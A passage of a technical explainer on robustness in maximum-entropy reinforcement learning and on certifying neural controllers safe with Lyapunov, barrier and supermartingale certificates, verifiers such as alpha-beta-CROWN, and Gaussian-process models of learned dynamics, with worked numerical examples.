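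The second policy is less fragile than the bound implies. If the adversary concentrates on whichever action the policy prefers, the same budget lets it divert the system on about 2% of steps. At least 13% of episodes then run undisturbed, so any policy earns at least 13 points. The bound is so much lower because the proof lets the adversary offset a disturbance to one action by assigning the other action's next state a probability above 1, which no real system could have.

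Eysenbach and Levine also give a formula for ε, from which they conclude that the set is at least as large as the policy's total entropy. A policy with an entropy of 10 bits would have ε of at least 10 bits, and a larger α would make the set larger still. However, a larger ε also lowers the bound. Substituting their formula into the corrected inequality makes the policy entropy cancel completely, which leaves

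expected return under p̃ ≥ T exp( E[(1/T) Σ ln r] − K )

where K is the expected total KL divergence from p to p̃ over the episode. Steps 2 and 3 of the proof already give this bound for every policy, random or not.

The ratios that define the set are unweighted, so an adversary that eliminates a one-in-a-million transition makes the measure infinite, even if the transition was harmful. In Eysenbach and Levine's example with Gaussian noise, the adversary must increase the noise, because the measure is infinite if the noise stays the same. In an unbounded state space, the measure is infinite even if the adversary changes nothing, because the ratio is then 1 everywhere and its integral diverges. The nominal dynamics therefore lie outside the set for every ε. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that they don't know how the set relates to the KL sets of robust Markov decision processes, and that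 maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over those sets.

### Why no entropy bonus can equal a worst case over dynamics

Could a better proof turn the lower bound for dynamics into an exact equality? Ashlag and colleagues show that it could not, with a very short argument. Suppose some regulariser Ω, which depends on the policy and the nominal dynamics but not on the reward, satisfied

worst-case return = nominal return + Ω

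for some uncertainty set of dynamics. Now let every step earn 1 point in a ten-step episode. The return is 10 under any dynamics, so the worst case is also 10, and Ω must be 0. But Ω doesn't depend on the reward, so it must be 0 for every other reward function too. The argument covers the entropy of actions, of states or of both. It doesn't exclude lower bounds.

A regulariser that captures changes in the dynamics therefore has to depend on the values of the states the agent might reach. In the earlier total variation example, the penalty was the radius, 0.1, times the gap of 10 between the two states' values, so it would be zero if the values were equal. *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence between Robustness and Regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) accordingly uses a regulariser that depends on the value function.

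### Experiments with random policies

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In one, Eysenbach and Levine used SAC to train a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, once with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and once with a coefficient close to zero. After training, they placed a row of blocks, each 3 cm wide, between the puck and the goal. The policy trained with the near-zero coefficient always used the same route and nearly always hit the blocks. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got past them.

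Another test displaced the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. All the policies did well without the displacement, but only the one with the largest coefficient coped with the larger displacements. A third test, in which a robot inserts a peg into a hole, comes closest to a worst case because an optimiser searched for the most harmful position of the hole. Both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. At 1.5 or 2 cm only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that both failed.

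Eysenbach and Levine also tested SAC on the benchmark with changed masses that Tessler and colleagues had used for their action-robust methods. With a large entropy coefficient, SAC did about as well as those methods or better, without training an adversary. Eysenbach and Levine used five seeds and 30 test episodes per policy.

Adding noise to an ordinary policy doesn't have the same effect. In a navigation task with costly regions near the start, the maximum-entropy policy moved precisely at first and became more random once it had passed those regions. It often avoided a new obstacle later in the episode. An ordinary policy with random noise could also avoid the obstacle, but only by entering the costly regions.

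These tests are evidence about SAC as people normally use it, but they do little to test the dynamics theorem. The pushing task, for example, kept its standard reward instead of the pessimistic one. The test of changed rewards is close to circular. Its adversarial reward function is r − ln π, whose expected value is the ordinary reward plus the policy entropy. SAC won that test on four tasks, but the score was almost the quantity SAC was trained to maximise.

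Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an entropy bonus makes policies more robust to noisy observations on two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation. They trained ten PPO policies at each of five entropy levels without noise, then added noise to the policies' observations. Increasing the bonus improved robustness up to an intermediate level. Above that level, robustness kept improving on the Lorenz equations but got worse on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation. The bonus was zero after the first quarter of training, so the rest of training optimised the ordinary objective. Entropy seems to have helped by guiding training towards smoother policies, which is not the mechanism in Eysenbach and Levine's proof.

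### Randomness over states instead of actions

A policy can choose its actions randomly and still stay close to a single route. Ashlag and colleagues therefore study a bonus for the entropy of d, the distribution of states that the policy visits. With S states, the worst-case return over a set of reward functions is then exactly

E[r] + α (H(d) − ln S) − b

This formula for state entropy resembles the one for policy entropy, but the worst-case reward now depends on where the policy spends its time, whereas before it depended only on how likely each action was in a given state. The adversary can therefore lower the reward along the whole of a route the policy often takes.

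Ashlag and colleagues also prove a lower bound for changed dynamics, using the same importance weights and Jensen steps but keeping the budget in the result. The bound covers dynamics under which the policy visits its usual states at least nearly as often as before. Adding policy entropy at the same α lowers the bound without changing the set of dynamics it covers. They don't claim that the bound is tight, and they found that policy entropy often helped in practice.

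Their main experiments used an 8 × 8 grid in which an agent walks to a goal. They compared policies trained with no bonus, with policy entropy, and with state entropy plus some policy entropy. For each bonus, they chose the largest coefficient that reduced normal performance by less than 5%. They used 25 seeds with 200 test episodes per policy.

| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| A large wall blocks part of the grid | State entropy clearly best |
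| Small obstacles scattered evenly | Both bonuses help, policy entropy slightly ahead |
| The goal moves to a random place | Policy entropy helps, state entropy helps more |

On the puck-pushing task with a wall in the way, Ashlag and colleagues again found that state entropy did substantially better than policy entropy. Eysenbach and Levine had found that policy entropy was often enough to get around an obstacle on this task, but they used SAC and a row of small blocks rather than PPO and a wall, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Policy entropy probably helps when the policy's random variation is wide enough to reach past the obstacle.

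State entropy is harder to estimate than policy entropy. With a common estimator, its error after n rollouts shrinks like n^(−1/D), where D is the number of state dimensions, whereas errors in return or policy entropy shrink like n^(−1/2). Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts for policy entropy and 64 times as many for state entropy in six dimensions. Too few rollouts can even reverse the effect of maximising entropy. If the algorithm estimates state entropy from a single rollout, the best way to visit many states is to take the longest possible path every time, so its behaviour becomes deterministic. In the pushing task with only four rollouts per estimate, state entropy could do worse than policy entropy once the wall was in place. Normal performance hardly changed, so the problem would have been missed without a robustness test.

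### Rare disasters

An entropy bonus can make the worst episodes much worse. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any α above zero and any amount of harm, there is a task in which the bonus lowers the CVaR of the return (the average return over the worst episodes) by that amount.

The construction relies on two actions with nearly the same average return. Suppose a safe action always returns 10 points, while a risky one returns 20.1 with probability 0.99 and −990 with probability 0.01, for an average of 9.999. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the safe action, so every episode returns 10. With α = 1, the softmax policy takes the risky action about half the time, because the 0.001 difference in average return is small compared with the entropy bonus. It therefore loses 990 points in about 0.5% of episodes, and the average over the worst 1% of episodes falls from 10 to about −490.

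This is consistent with the reward guarantee, which concerns expected values. With the entropy bonus, the policy chooses the two actions almost equally often because their average returns are nearly the same. A penalty large enough to change those averages would fix this example, but the designer would have to know about the disaster in advance.

### When the bonus misleads learning

The entropy bonus can also lead a policy into states from which it can't recover. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) illustrates this with a task of two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first choice leads to a good state, and any other choice leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second choice between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point and anything else loses 20. In the bad state, every choice loses 1.

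An ordinary learner should clearly go to the good state and act precisely there. But with α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the value of each state including its entropy bonus is

good state: ln(0.2 × e^0.99) ≈ −0.62

bad state: ln(2 × e^−0.99) ≈ −0.30

The factors 0.2 and 2 are the widths of the ranges of sensible actions. All actions in the bad state are equally poor, so the policy can collect the full entropy bonus there. As a result, the best maximum-entropy policy enters the bad state more often than the good state. In the experiment, SAC settled in the middle of the wrong half, while PPO found the right half. More training would not have helped SAC, because the wrong half scores higher under its objective.

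Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any task with continuous actions, they can add intermediate states that leave the best achievable return unchanged but make the best maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task. The proof uses specially designed states, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but their experiments suggest that it occurs in realistic simulations. SAC did worse than PPO on a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot, and better on three other tasks, including Hopper. On the quadrotor, SAC learned quickly with a simplified model of flight but always failed with a realistic one.

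To check the cause, they trained a second value network without entropy bonuses and switched to it wherever the two networks disagreed strongly. The modified SAC steered the vehicle back onto its path and kept the quadrotor on course. They present the modification as a diagnosis, not a practical algorithm, because comparing values over the whole action space is unrealistic in high dimensions.

A smaller coefficient would also solve the two-decision task, because the good state has the higher value once α falls below about 0.86. But Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness appears only with fairly large coefficients, so being robust can conflict with solving the task when the task demands precision.

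### Entropy with failure penalties

Penalties for failure can also stop a policy from collecting entropy in hopeless states. In the same two-decision task, raising the loss in the bad state from 1 to 1.5 points is enough to make the good state preferable. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study this combination of entropy and failure penalties in *Viability of Future Actions*. They address safety more directly than the other work on entropy because they examine whether a policy still satisfies its safety constraints when its actions become noisier than in training, rather than whether its return stays high.

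Their explanation starts from the fact that a safe policy's entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions there. This maximum is 1.39 with four safe actions and zero with one. With α = 1 and no discounting, a policy therefore earns up to 13.9 points less entropy bonus over ten steps through a passage with only one safe action at each step than over ten steps where four are safe. A policy that maximises reward plus entropy will tend to avoid such passages.

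An entropy bonus may help the braking car because it favours braking early, while the car still has a choice of safe decelerations. At 12 m/s and 15 m from the wall, any deceleration between 4.8 and 6 m/s² is safe. At the same speed 12 m from the wall, only full braking is safe, which leaves no margin for error. In a grid world with a cliff, Massiani and colleagues found that higher temperatures moved the policy's most likely path farther from the edge and lengthened it.

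They also prove that, with finite state and action sets and deterministic dynamics, failure penalties can approximate the constrained problem as closely as desired. No finite penalty makes the stochastic policy perfectly safe, because a softmax always leaves some probability on unsafe actions. But above some finite penalty, the most likely action in each state is the same as in the constrained problem, so a policy that always takes that action is safe. They found the added robustness to noisy actions empirically and leave a theoretical account to future work.

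### Could the bound serve as a safety certificate?

Eysenbach and Levine's theorem bounds the expected return, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still fail badly in some episodes. A designer could try to address this by setting the reward to 1 on safe steps and close to 0 on unsafe ones. But to show that a 100-step episode contains a violation with probability at most 1%, the bound would have to guarantee an average of at least 99.99 safe steps per episode.

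The corrected bound can rarely do this. If the set includes the nominal dynamics, the entropy terms must reduce it by no more than 0.0001 over the episode, or a millionth per step. With two actions, the policy would have to choose each with a probability within about 0.001 of one half, so the bound could only work for a system that stays safe under almost uniformly random actions and therefore hardly needs a controller.

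The assumptions are also hard to check. An engineer would need the nominal transition probabilities and reason to believe that the real machine lies in a set defined by unweighted ratios. The guarantee applies to the stochastic policy, whereas the safe policy of Massiani and colleagues takes only the most likely action. Such a policy has no entropy, and in the bandit its guarantee falls from 1.62 to 1.31.

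A more direct argument uses a more familiar assumption and gives a better certificate, one that bounds the probability of a violation. If the total KL divergence between the nominal and true dynamics over an episode is at most K, that probability can rise by at most √(K/2), whatever the policy's entropy. A policy that never fails in the nominal model would then fail in at most 1% of real episodes if K is at most 0.0002. This requirement is strict, and K is infinite for a deterministic model with even a slight error.

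## Proving a neural controller safe with Lyapunov and barrier functions

To prove that a policy meets a hard constraint, an engineer has to show that none of infinitely many trajectories breaks it. Instead of following whole trajectories, control theorists use a function of the state whose value changes in a controlled way as the system moves, and check an inequality in each state. The idea dates from the late 1800s, but according to *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), finding such a function for a complicated machine took much intuition and luck until recently. Researchers now train neural networks to represent the function and use software to check the inequality.

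### Barrier functions keep the system in a safe set

A barrier function h is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In continuous time, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh wherever h ≥ 0

for some constant α > 0. It lets h fall, but more and more slowly as h approaches zero. To see why this is enough, multiply h by e^(αt). While h ≥ 0, the rate of change of the product is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which is never negative. So h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and a trajectory that starts with h above zero can never reach zero.

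For the car approaching a wall, let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed, and take

h = d − v²/12

where v²/12 is the stopping distance at the nominal 6 m/s². If the policy brakes at u m/s², h changes at the rate v(u/6 − 1). At 12 m/s and 15 m from the wall, h is 3. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes 12(u/6 − 1) ≥ −3, so the policy must brake at 4.5 m/s² or more. That is slightly less than the constant 4.8 m/s² the car needs to stop in time, but the condition demands harder braking as h shrinks, up to the full 6 m/s².

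On the wet road, where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², h falls by 4 per second even under full braking, so the condition fails and the proof doesn't apply. If the designer doesn't know the dynamics and has to learn a model of them, the certificate must account for the model's errors.

The argument also relies on the policy receiving the exact state. If the speedometer reads 12 m/s but the true speed is 12.5, the stopping distance is 13.0 m instead of 12, so the car needs about a metre of extra margin. Dawson and colleagues describe a general version of this correction. It tightens the barrier condition using a bound on the measurement error and limits on how fast h and its rate of change vary with the state. The tighter condition is harder to satisfy, and in 2022 they knew of no published work that had learned a function satisfying it.

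### Lyapunov functions bring the system to a target

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. Write g(x) for the state that follows x when the policy chooses the action. In discrete time, a convenient condition is

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it tends to zero. If V is continuous and the state stays in a bounded region, the state must then approach the target, because V is positive everywhere else.

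A learned V rarely satisfies the inequality everywhere, so the proof must also show that the system stays where the inequality holds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, choose a box B around the target and a level ρ. For every state x in the box, they require that either V(x) ≥ ρ, or else both of the following hold:

- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)
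- g(x) lies in B

If a state is in the box and its V is below ρ, the next state is also in the box and has a lower V, so the same argument applies at the next step. Every trajectory that starts in this region therefore stays there and converges to the target. If the region contains no unsafe state, the same check also proves safety. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses bisection to find the largest ρ for which its condition holds.

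The proof needs only a small change to handle bounded disturbances. If a disturbance adds at most ν to V at each step, then from any state with V ≤ ρ, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν, which is no more than ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the system stays in the region under any disturbance that adds up to 0.1 to V per step, although it may no longer settle exactly at the target. The check must then cover every combination of state and disturbance.

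In continuous time, the condition is dV/dt ≤ −κV. A neural network seldom satisfies it exactly at the target, so Li and colleagues don't require it in a small region where V is below some c₁. They prove that trajectories starting with V at most c₂ enter this region and stay there, provided that they can't escape through the sides of the box. The inequality implies they enter within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ, or about 46 seconds for c₂ = 1, c₁ = 0.01 and κ = 0.1 per second. This guarantees that the system gets close to the target and stays close, which is usually enough in practice.

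When a legged robot's foot lands, the robot's velocity changes almost instantly. A condition on dV/dt doesn't limit how much V can jump then, so the proof needs a separate condition for each type of impact. A discrete-time model can include the impact in g, but then the certificate applies only at the time steps.

### Training the policy and certificate together

For linear dynamics, standard software can find a quadratic Lyapunov function by solving a matrix equation. For polynomial dynamics, engineers can search for a polynomial certificate with sum-of-squares optimisation, but this becomes expensive as the degree grows, and searching for a controller at the same time makes the problem much harder. Neural networks can represent a wider range of functions, and gradient descent can adjust the policy and the certificate together. The usual training loop has four steps:

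1. Sample states from the region of interest.
2. Train both networks to reduce the average violation of the conditions over the samples. For the discrete-time Lyapunov condition, the violation in state x is max(0, V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x)).
3. Run a verifier, a program that looks for a violation anywhere in the region.
4. If it finds one, add that state to the samples and return to step 2. If it proves that there are none, stop.

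Computer scientists call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Dawson and colleagues credit Chang, Roohi and Gao with the first joint training of a policy and a Lyapunov function, in 2019. In that work, joint training certified a larger region than keeping a standard linear controller fixed or using sum-of-squares methods.

The loop may never finish because, as Manganaris and colleagues point out, the chosen family of networks may not contain a valid certificate. Some methods therefore enlarge the network when training gets stuck. A failed search doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, since a different function might still prove it safe.

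### Why zero training loss is not a proof

The loss in the second step covers only the sampled states. Dawson and colleagues train a certificate for an inverted pendulum on 10,000 sampled states. If the condition fails on 0.01% of the region, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 independent random samples will miss every violation. Even a single small violating patch can let a trajectory escape.

For a fixed number of samples, the gaps between them grow with the number of state variables. Dawson and colleagues use 100,000 samples for a satellite with six state variables. A grid with that many points would have fewer than seven values per variable. Drawing more samples can support a statistical claim about how much of the region satisfies the condition, but it cannot prove that the whole region does.

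Ma and colleagues learn a safety index that works like a barrier function with the sign reversed. They have no model of the dynamics to give a verifier, so they check numerically whether the index allows safe control in the states their agents experienced. These checks are useful evidence, but they don't prove safety, so the index is only a candidate certificate.

One way to check the states between grid points is to bound how quickly the condition's value can change. If it changes by at most L per unit of distance, a large enough margin at each grid point ensures that the condition also holds between them. This works well in two dimensions, where 200 values per variable make 40,000 points, but the same spacing in six dimensions requires 64 trillion. The method also assumes the worst possible change between every pair of neighbouring points, so it can reject a valid certificate.

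### Solvers that divide the problem into cases

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver expresses a violation as equations and inequalities and searches for a solution, rather than checking individual points. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid throughout the region.

The difficulty comes largely from the number of on/off combinations the neurons can take. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is off when its input z is negative and on when z is positive. A network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations, or over a billion for 30 neurons. A solver can often rule out many combinations at once, but its running time typically still grows exponentially with network size.

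A mixed-integer program represents the same choice with a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output y of the neuron satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

Setting b = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting b = 1 forces it to equal z. All these constraints are linear, so engineers can use standard optimisation software. The dynamics must then be piecewise linear too, which excludes the v² in the car's barrier function and the sines and cosines in a robot arm's equations. SMT solvers such as dReal can handle these functions.

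### Bounding the network over whole boxes

Li and colleagues' verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes a lower bound on the certificate condition over a box of states instead of solving for each neuron exactly. If the bound is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and repeats the computation on each piece, a procedure called branch-and-bound.

The verifier computes the bounds by enclosing each nonlinear operation between two straight lines. When the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is at least sz for any slope s between 0 and 1, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each operation with the appropriate line, until it has a linear function of the state. The minimum of this function over a box is easy to compute.

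A small example shows the effect of splitting. Suppose the certificate is valid wherever

F(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

is positive, and x lies between −1 and 1. The true minimum of F is 0.2. Taking the worst value of each term separately gives 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8, which proves nothing. The straight lines ReLU(x) ≥ x/2 and ReLU(x − 0.5) ≤ (x + 1)/4 improve this to

F(x) ≥ 0.2 + x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = −0.3

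which is better but still negative. Now split the interval at zero. On the left, both neurons are off and F is exactly 0.2. On the right, the first neuron is on, so its output is x, and the second is at most x/2. The bound there is 0.2 + x − x = 0.2, which completes the proof. Worst values of separate terms would still give −0.8 on the right, because they ignore that both neurons depend on the same x.

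One pass of bound propagation takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. SMT and mixed-integer solvers usually make little use of such hardware. For branch-and-bound, the number of state variables is a greater obstacle than the number of neurons. Cutting each side of the region into ten pieces produces 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. The verifier needs fewer boxes if it splits only unresolved ones and cuts each along the side with the largest product of length and linear-bound slope.

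Boxes near the target are particularly hard to verify because V and the amount by which it falls are both close to zero there, so even a slightly loose bound leaves the sign of the change undecided. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* changes the splitting rule to favour cuts at the target. In one example, Li and colleagues instead allow a tolerance of one millionth in the inequality. This weakens the claim very close to the target, where V might stop falling.

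A tolerance that small is also comparable to rounding error. Near 10, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about one millionth apart. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the verifier and the robot's computer both round their results. A rigorous certificate therefore needs bounds that the verifier rounds outwards and enough margin to cover the controller's rounding.

In practice, the verifier first searches for a counterexample with gradient descent, then tries a single pass of bound propagation, and splits boxes only if both are inconclusive. It reports that the condition is verified or false, or that time ran out. Since the bounds are differentiable, engineers can also include them in the training loss, which favours controllers whose bounds are tight enough to verify.

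### Enclosing every reachable state

Engineers can also verify a trained controller without a certificate function by computing which states the system could reach. They start with a box X₀ that contains every initial state, use bound propagation to find a box X₁ that contains every possible next state, and repeat. If none of the boxes up to step T touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for T steps. If one of these later boxes also lies entirely inside X₀, the same boxes contain all future states, so the controller is safe at every future step.

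The boxes can grow even when the true set of states doesn't. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees. The smallest upright square that contains a square rotated by 45 degrees has sides √2 times as long, so after ten steps the computed box is 32 times as wide as the original. The method may then report a collision that cannot happen.

Bounding several steps together reduces this error. Eight rotations of 45 degrees make a full turn, and linear bounds on all eight steps at once give exactly the original square. With a neural policy, the bounds are no longer exact, and each extra step makes the calculation larger. Splitting the initial box also reduces the error, but it creates more boxes to track.

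Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safest possible controller against an adversary with bounded actions, which is harder than checking a given controller. The traditional method stores its solution on a grid over the state space, so it quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Neural networks can approximate the solution in higher dimensions, but the approximation then needs its own proof.

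### Certificates for random dynamics

If noise can occasionally push the system anywhere, no barrier function can guarantee safety with certainty. A supermartingale, a quantity that doesn't increase on average from one step to the next, can still bound the probability of failure. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use one for reach-avoid tasks, in which a system must reach a target without entering an unsafe set. Their function V must satisfy four conditions, for some λ > 1 and ε > 0:

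1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every initial state.
3. V is at least λ in every unsafe state.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is at most λ, the expected value of V at the next step is lower by at least ε.

To see what these conditions guarantee, stop the system when it reaches the target or V reaches λ. V starts at 1 or less, loses at least ε per step on average and can't go below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε. The system therefore stops with probability 1. When it does, the expected value of V is still at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that V has reached λ is at most 1/λ. In all other cases the system has reached the target safely, so

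P(reach the target safely) ≥ 1 − 1/λ

To make this probability at least p, a designer needs λ ≥ 1/(1 − p), so p = 0.99 requires λ ≥ 100. The guarantee holds for all time, which a finite set of test runs can't establish by itself.

Checking the fourth condition requires knowing the dynamics and the noise distribution. Suppose V rises by half with probability 0.3 and otherwise halves. On average, it is multiplied by 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the true probability of a rise is 0.6, the factor is 1.1 and the proof fails. When the noise distribution is unknown, the certificate therefore has to cover a set of distributions.

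Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for the case where V changes by at most m in a single step and its expected value shrinks by a factor γ < 1 at every step. V then needs at least N steps to rise from 1 to λ, where N is (λ − 1)/m rounded down. The value of V at step t, divided by γᵗ, doesn't increase on average. When V reaches λ, this quantity is at least λ/γᴺ, so the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ.

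With γ = 0.99, m = 0.5 and λ = 10, the guaranteed probability of success rises from 0.9 to about 0.917. Žikelić and colleagues also list much larger improvements for λ = 100 and λ = 1,000, but no certificate with the same γ and m could reach those values of λ in their test environment, because when V is 100, it would have to fall by 1 on average, and it can't change by more than 0.5. The largest feasible λ is 50, where the guarantee rises from 0.98 to about 0.9925. The theorem is still correct, but with m = 0.5 it can't reduce the bound on failure by more than a factor of about 2.7, whatever the value of γ.

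### Combining policies for longer tasks

A single certificate is often too hard to find for a long task. CLAPS, by Žikelić and colleagues, divides the task into a graph whose nodes are regions of the state space and edges are shorter reach-avoid tasks. For each edge, it trains a policy and a supermartingale, and searches for the highest success probability it can prove. It multiplies these probabilities along each route and drops any region where the product has already fallen below the required probability p. Multiplication is valid because each certificate covers every state in its starting region, so it doesn't matter exactly where in that region the previous policy finished.

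CLAPS was tested on a robot that moves between nine rooms, with random noise at every step. The state is only the robot's position on a 3 × 3 floor, and the walls are unsafe. A single PPO policy for the whole journey occasionally hit a wall, and the earlier method without decomposition failed to certify any policy for that journey. CLAPS found a route of three subtasks with certified probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to a guarantee of about 33% for the full journey.

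The plotted runs of the combined policy never hit a wall, so the true probability is likely much higher than 33%. Still, a certificate this loose is of little use for deciding whether to run a real robot. Guaranteeing 99% over three equally difficult subtasks would require about 99.67% on each. With the basic bound, that would require a λ of about 300, compared with the 3 or 4 that gives probabilities like those in the experiment.

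Decomposition also depends on finding the right intermediate regions. The algorithm could not certify the most obvious route, through the bottom right room, but it found another. CLAPS handles tasks that combine reach-avoid goals in sequence or as alternatives, but it may fail to return a policy even when a suitable one exists.

### How large a system can be

In 2022, Dawson and colleagues reported that certificates had been proved exhaustively only for small networks. One mixed-integer method had handled 16 neurons, SMT methods had reached 30, and more advanced mixed-integer tools for neural networks seemed limited to fewer than 200. For their own example of a car with seven state variables, they used a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, which exceeds the roughly 100 neurons they considered feasible for certificate verification. The controller followed its reference paths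 well in simulation, but simulation does not check the certificate exhaustively.

Some much larger systems have weaker guarantees. Dawson and colleagues mention a learned barrier certificate for more than 1,000 agents, which is possible because the agents have the same dynamics and can share one function. The certificate's verification relies on a statistical bound on its errors between samples, so the number of agents isn't comparable to the system sizes that solvers have checked exhaustively.

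Bound propagation has made it possible to verify larger networks, so a network's size is now a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A large network that controls two state variables may be easier to verify than a small one that controls twelve. The systems verified so far with random dynamics are even smaller. The nine-room experiment has two state variables, and Žikelić and colleagues allowed up to four hours for each subtask.

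Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools still handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with piecewise-linear activations, whereas leading robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. α,β-CROWN accepts most of the operations in a transformer, but its bounds may be too loose to prove anything about a large one. Policies that act on camera images are even harder to verify. Even a 100 × 100 greyscale image has 10,000 inputs, too many to divide into boxes, and the proof also requires a model of how each action changes the next image. Dawson and colleagues describe attempts to learn such models, but how the models' errors affect safety remains poorly understood.

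## Certifying safety while the dynamics are being learned

When engineers learn the dynamics from measurements, a Lyapunov or barrier proof has to allow for the model's errors, which are usually largest where nobody has measured. Collecting the missing measurements can be dangerous because the robot has to try actions whose results the model predicts badly. Several methods deal with both problems by certifying a small region, measuring only inside it, and using the new data to certify a larger one.

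### A prediction with an error band

A Gaussian process computes its predictions, and the standard deviation of each, from noisy measurements and a kernel k(x, x′). The kernel is a formula for how closely the unknown function's values at x and x′ should resemble each other. For the braking car, let the unknown function be the error in the nominal deceleration of 6 m/s² at speed x, and let

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 50)

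with speeds in m/s. After one measurement y at speed x₁, with noise variance λ, the predicted error and its variance at speed x are

μ(x) = k(x, x₁) y / (1 + λ) and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + λ)

With more measurements, matrices replace the fractions.

Suppose a test at 10 m/s shows that the brakes are 1 m/s² weaker than nominal, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². At 12 m/s, the model then predicts a deceleration of 5.09 m/s² with σ = 0.40. The band two standard deviations either side of that prediction runs from 4.3 to 5.9, so it includes values below the 4.8 m/s² the car needs. A second test, at 12 m/s but far from the wall, narrows the band. If the reading matches the prediction, σ falls to 0.10 and the lower edge of the band rises to 4.89.

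Two standard deviations are enough for about 95% confidence at one chosen speed, provided the true function resembles a random draw from the model. A certificate needs a band that contains the function in every state at once, and keeps doing so as data arrive. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, derive such a band from earlier theory. Its half-width is βσ, with

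β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

Here R bounds the spread of the noise, K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, and δ is the accepted probability that the band fails to contain the function somewhere. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, which grows with the function's height and with how sharply it varies. With this kernel, a single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, while any function that goes from −1 at 10 m/s to +1 at 12 m/s has a norm of at least 5.1.

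With B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the two brake tests give β = 5.1, and the lower edge of the band drops back to 4.59. Raising that edge above 4.8 again takes four matching tests at 12 m/s, or seven if the designer assumes B = 3.

### Growing a certified region

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, put this band into the Lyapunov condition. They fit a Gaussian process to the part of the dynamics that the nominal model leaves out. If the Lyapunov function V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, an error of βσ in the predicted next state changes V by at most L_Vβσ. They therefore check, at each point x of a grid of states, that

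V(μ) + L_Vβσ < V(x) − Lτ

where μ is the predicted next state and the last term covers the states between grid points. No state is farther than τ from the grid, and L limits how fast the one-step change in V can vary.

For example, let V(x) = 1, V(μ) = 0.85, L_V = 2, β = 2, L = 12 and τ = 0.005. With σ = 0.02, the left side is 0.93 and the right side is 0.94, so the state passes. With σ = 0.03, the left side is 0.97 and the state fails. The policy may still be safe there, but there isn't enough data yet to prove it.

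The algorithm starts from a policy that is known to stabilise the system in some small region, and then repeats four steps:

1. Adjust the policy to lower its predicted cost, with a penalty for failing the Lyapunov test.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid state with V ≤ c passes the test. The states with V ≤ c form the certified region.
3. Among the state-action pairs that keep the next state inside this region even at the upper edge of the band, pick the pair with the widest band.
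4. Drive the system to that state with the current policy, try the action, and add the result to the data.

The action in the fourth step may be one the policy would never choose, but it is safe because the system remains in the certified region, from which the policy can bring it back. Each measurement narrows the band, so more states pass and the region can grow. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole learning process, every certified region lies inside the true region of convergence and no exploratory action takes the system out of it. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, a fully observed state and a Lyapunov function given in advance.

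They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum, which has two state variables and a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The nominal model had too small a mass and no friction, and the policy was a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

The theorem doesn't quite cover this run because Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical band too conservative and fixed β at 2. By their account, this gives a high-probability condition for each state separately instead of for all states jointly. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables.

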